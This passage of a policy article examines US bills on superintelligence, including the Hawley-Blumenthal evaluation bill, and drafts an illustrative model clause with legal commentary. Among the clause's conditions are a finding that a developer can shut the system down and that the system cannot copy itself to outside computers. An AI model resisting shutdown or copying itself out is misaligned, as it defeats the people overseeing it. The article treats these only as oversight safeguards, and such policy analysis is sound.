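The Hawley and Blumenthal bill does nearly the reverse, delegating the investigation and leaving Congress to decide the principle later. A developer could not deploy an advanced system without complying with the Energy Department's evaluation programme, and would be fined $1 million for each day of violation. Within 360 days, the department would also have to give Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight. The options the department must develop include "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seems likely to arise, according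 to the bill's text on Congress.wiki.

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, its governance team likes this approach because developers would have to disclose essentially everything about a system and how they made it before releasing it. That evidence would make a later vote better informed. But the bill does not let the department reject a system that performs badly in its tests, and nothing obliges Congress to act on the recommendation. A company that complied could even argue that Congress had allowed it to release whatever it built. Adding a sentence to the bill saying that it does not authorize superintelligence would remove that argument.

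None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The two Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee after the November elections, and LegisLetter's record of S. 2938 shows no floor debate. All three lapse at noon on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Sanders and Casar have said their legislation should be a top priority for a Democratic Congress, but it would still face a filibuster and a President who wants to encourage superintelligence. Some people who want Congress to act do not support a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

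### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration and comes from no pending bill. It combines a ban, a regulator and a further vote.

Congress could ban any person, federal agency or contractor from training, possessing or releasing superintelligence unless it has approved the system by an enacted joint resolution naming the system and its developer. The statute would define superintelligence as an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. A designated Secretary could recommend approval only after publishing a finding, based on test results, that the developer can shut the system down at any time and that it cannot copy itself to outside computers. To prevent loss of human control, the Secretary could also license less capable AI systems, set tests and computing thresholds, and inspect developers. The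 Secretary could halt any training run for 30 days, but no emergency power would permit an exception to the ban. No other Act would permit superintelligence unless it referred to this statute.

**Subsection (a)** creates the prohibition that current law lacks. It names federal agencies and contractors so that the ban also covers a government project. A full bill would need penalties and a way to get an advance ruling on the definition.

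Subsection (b) satisfies *Chadha* by requiring an enacted joint resolution. Because the resolution must name the system, Congress can't accidentally approve a whole class of unknown ones.

Subsection (c) gives legislators evidence before they vote, but the Secretary cannot lift the ban. Dismissing him would therefore not get a system approved, though Congress could approve one without his recommendation. The finding has to rest partly on smaller systems, because the one in question does not exist yet.

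Subsection (d) expressly states the regulator's powers to answer a major questions challenge, and its opening words provide the intelligible principle. Gorsuch might want more detail about how much risk is acceptable.

**Subsection (e)** allows an official to stop a project in an emergency but never to start one.

Subsection (f) is meant to keep officials from finding permission in an old defence or export law, but it cannot bind a later Congress. The Supreme Court explained in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a new statute, if clear enough, can override an old one without mentioning it, so a few plain words in a future defence bill could still lift the ban.
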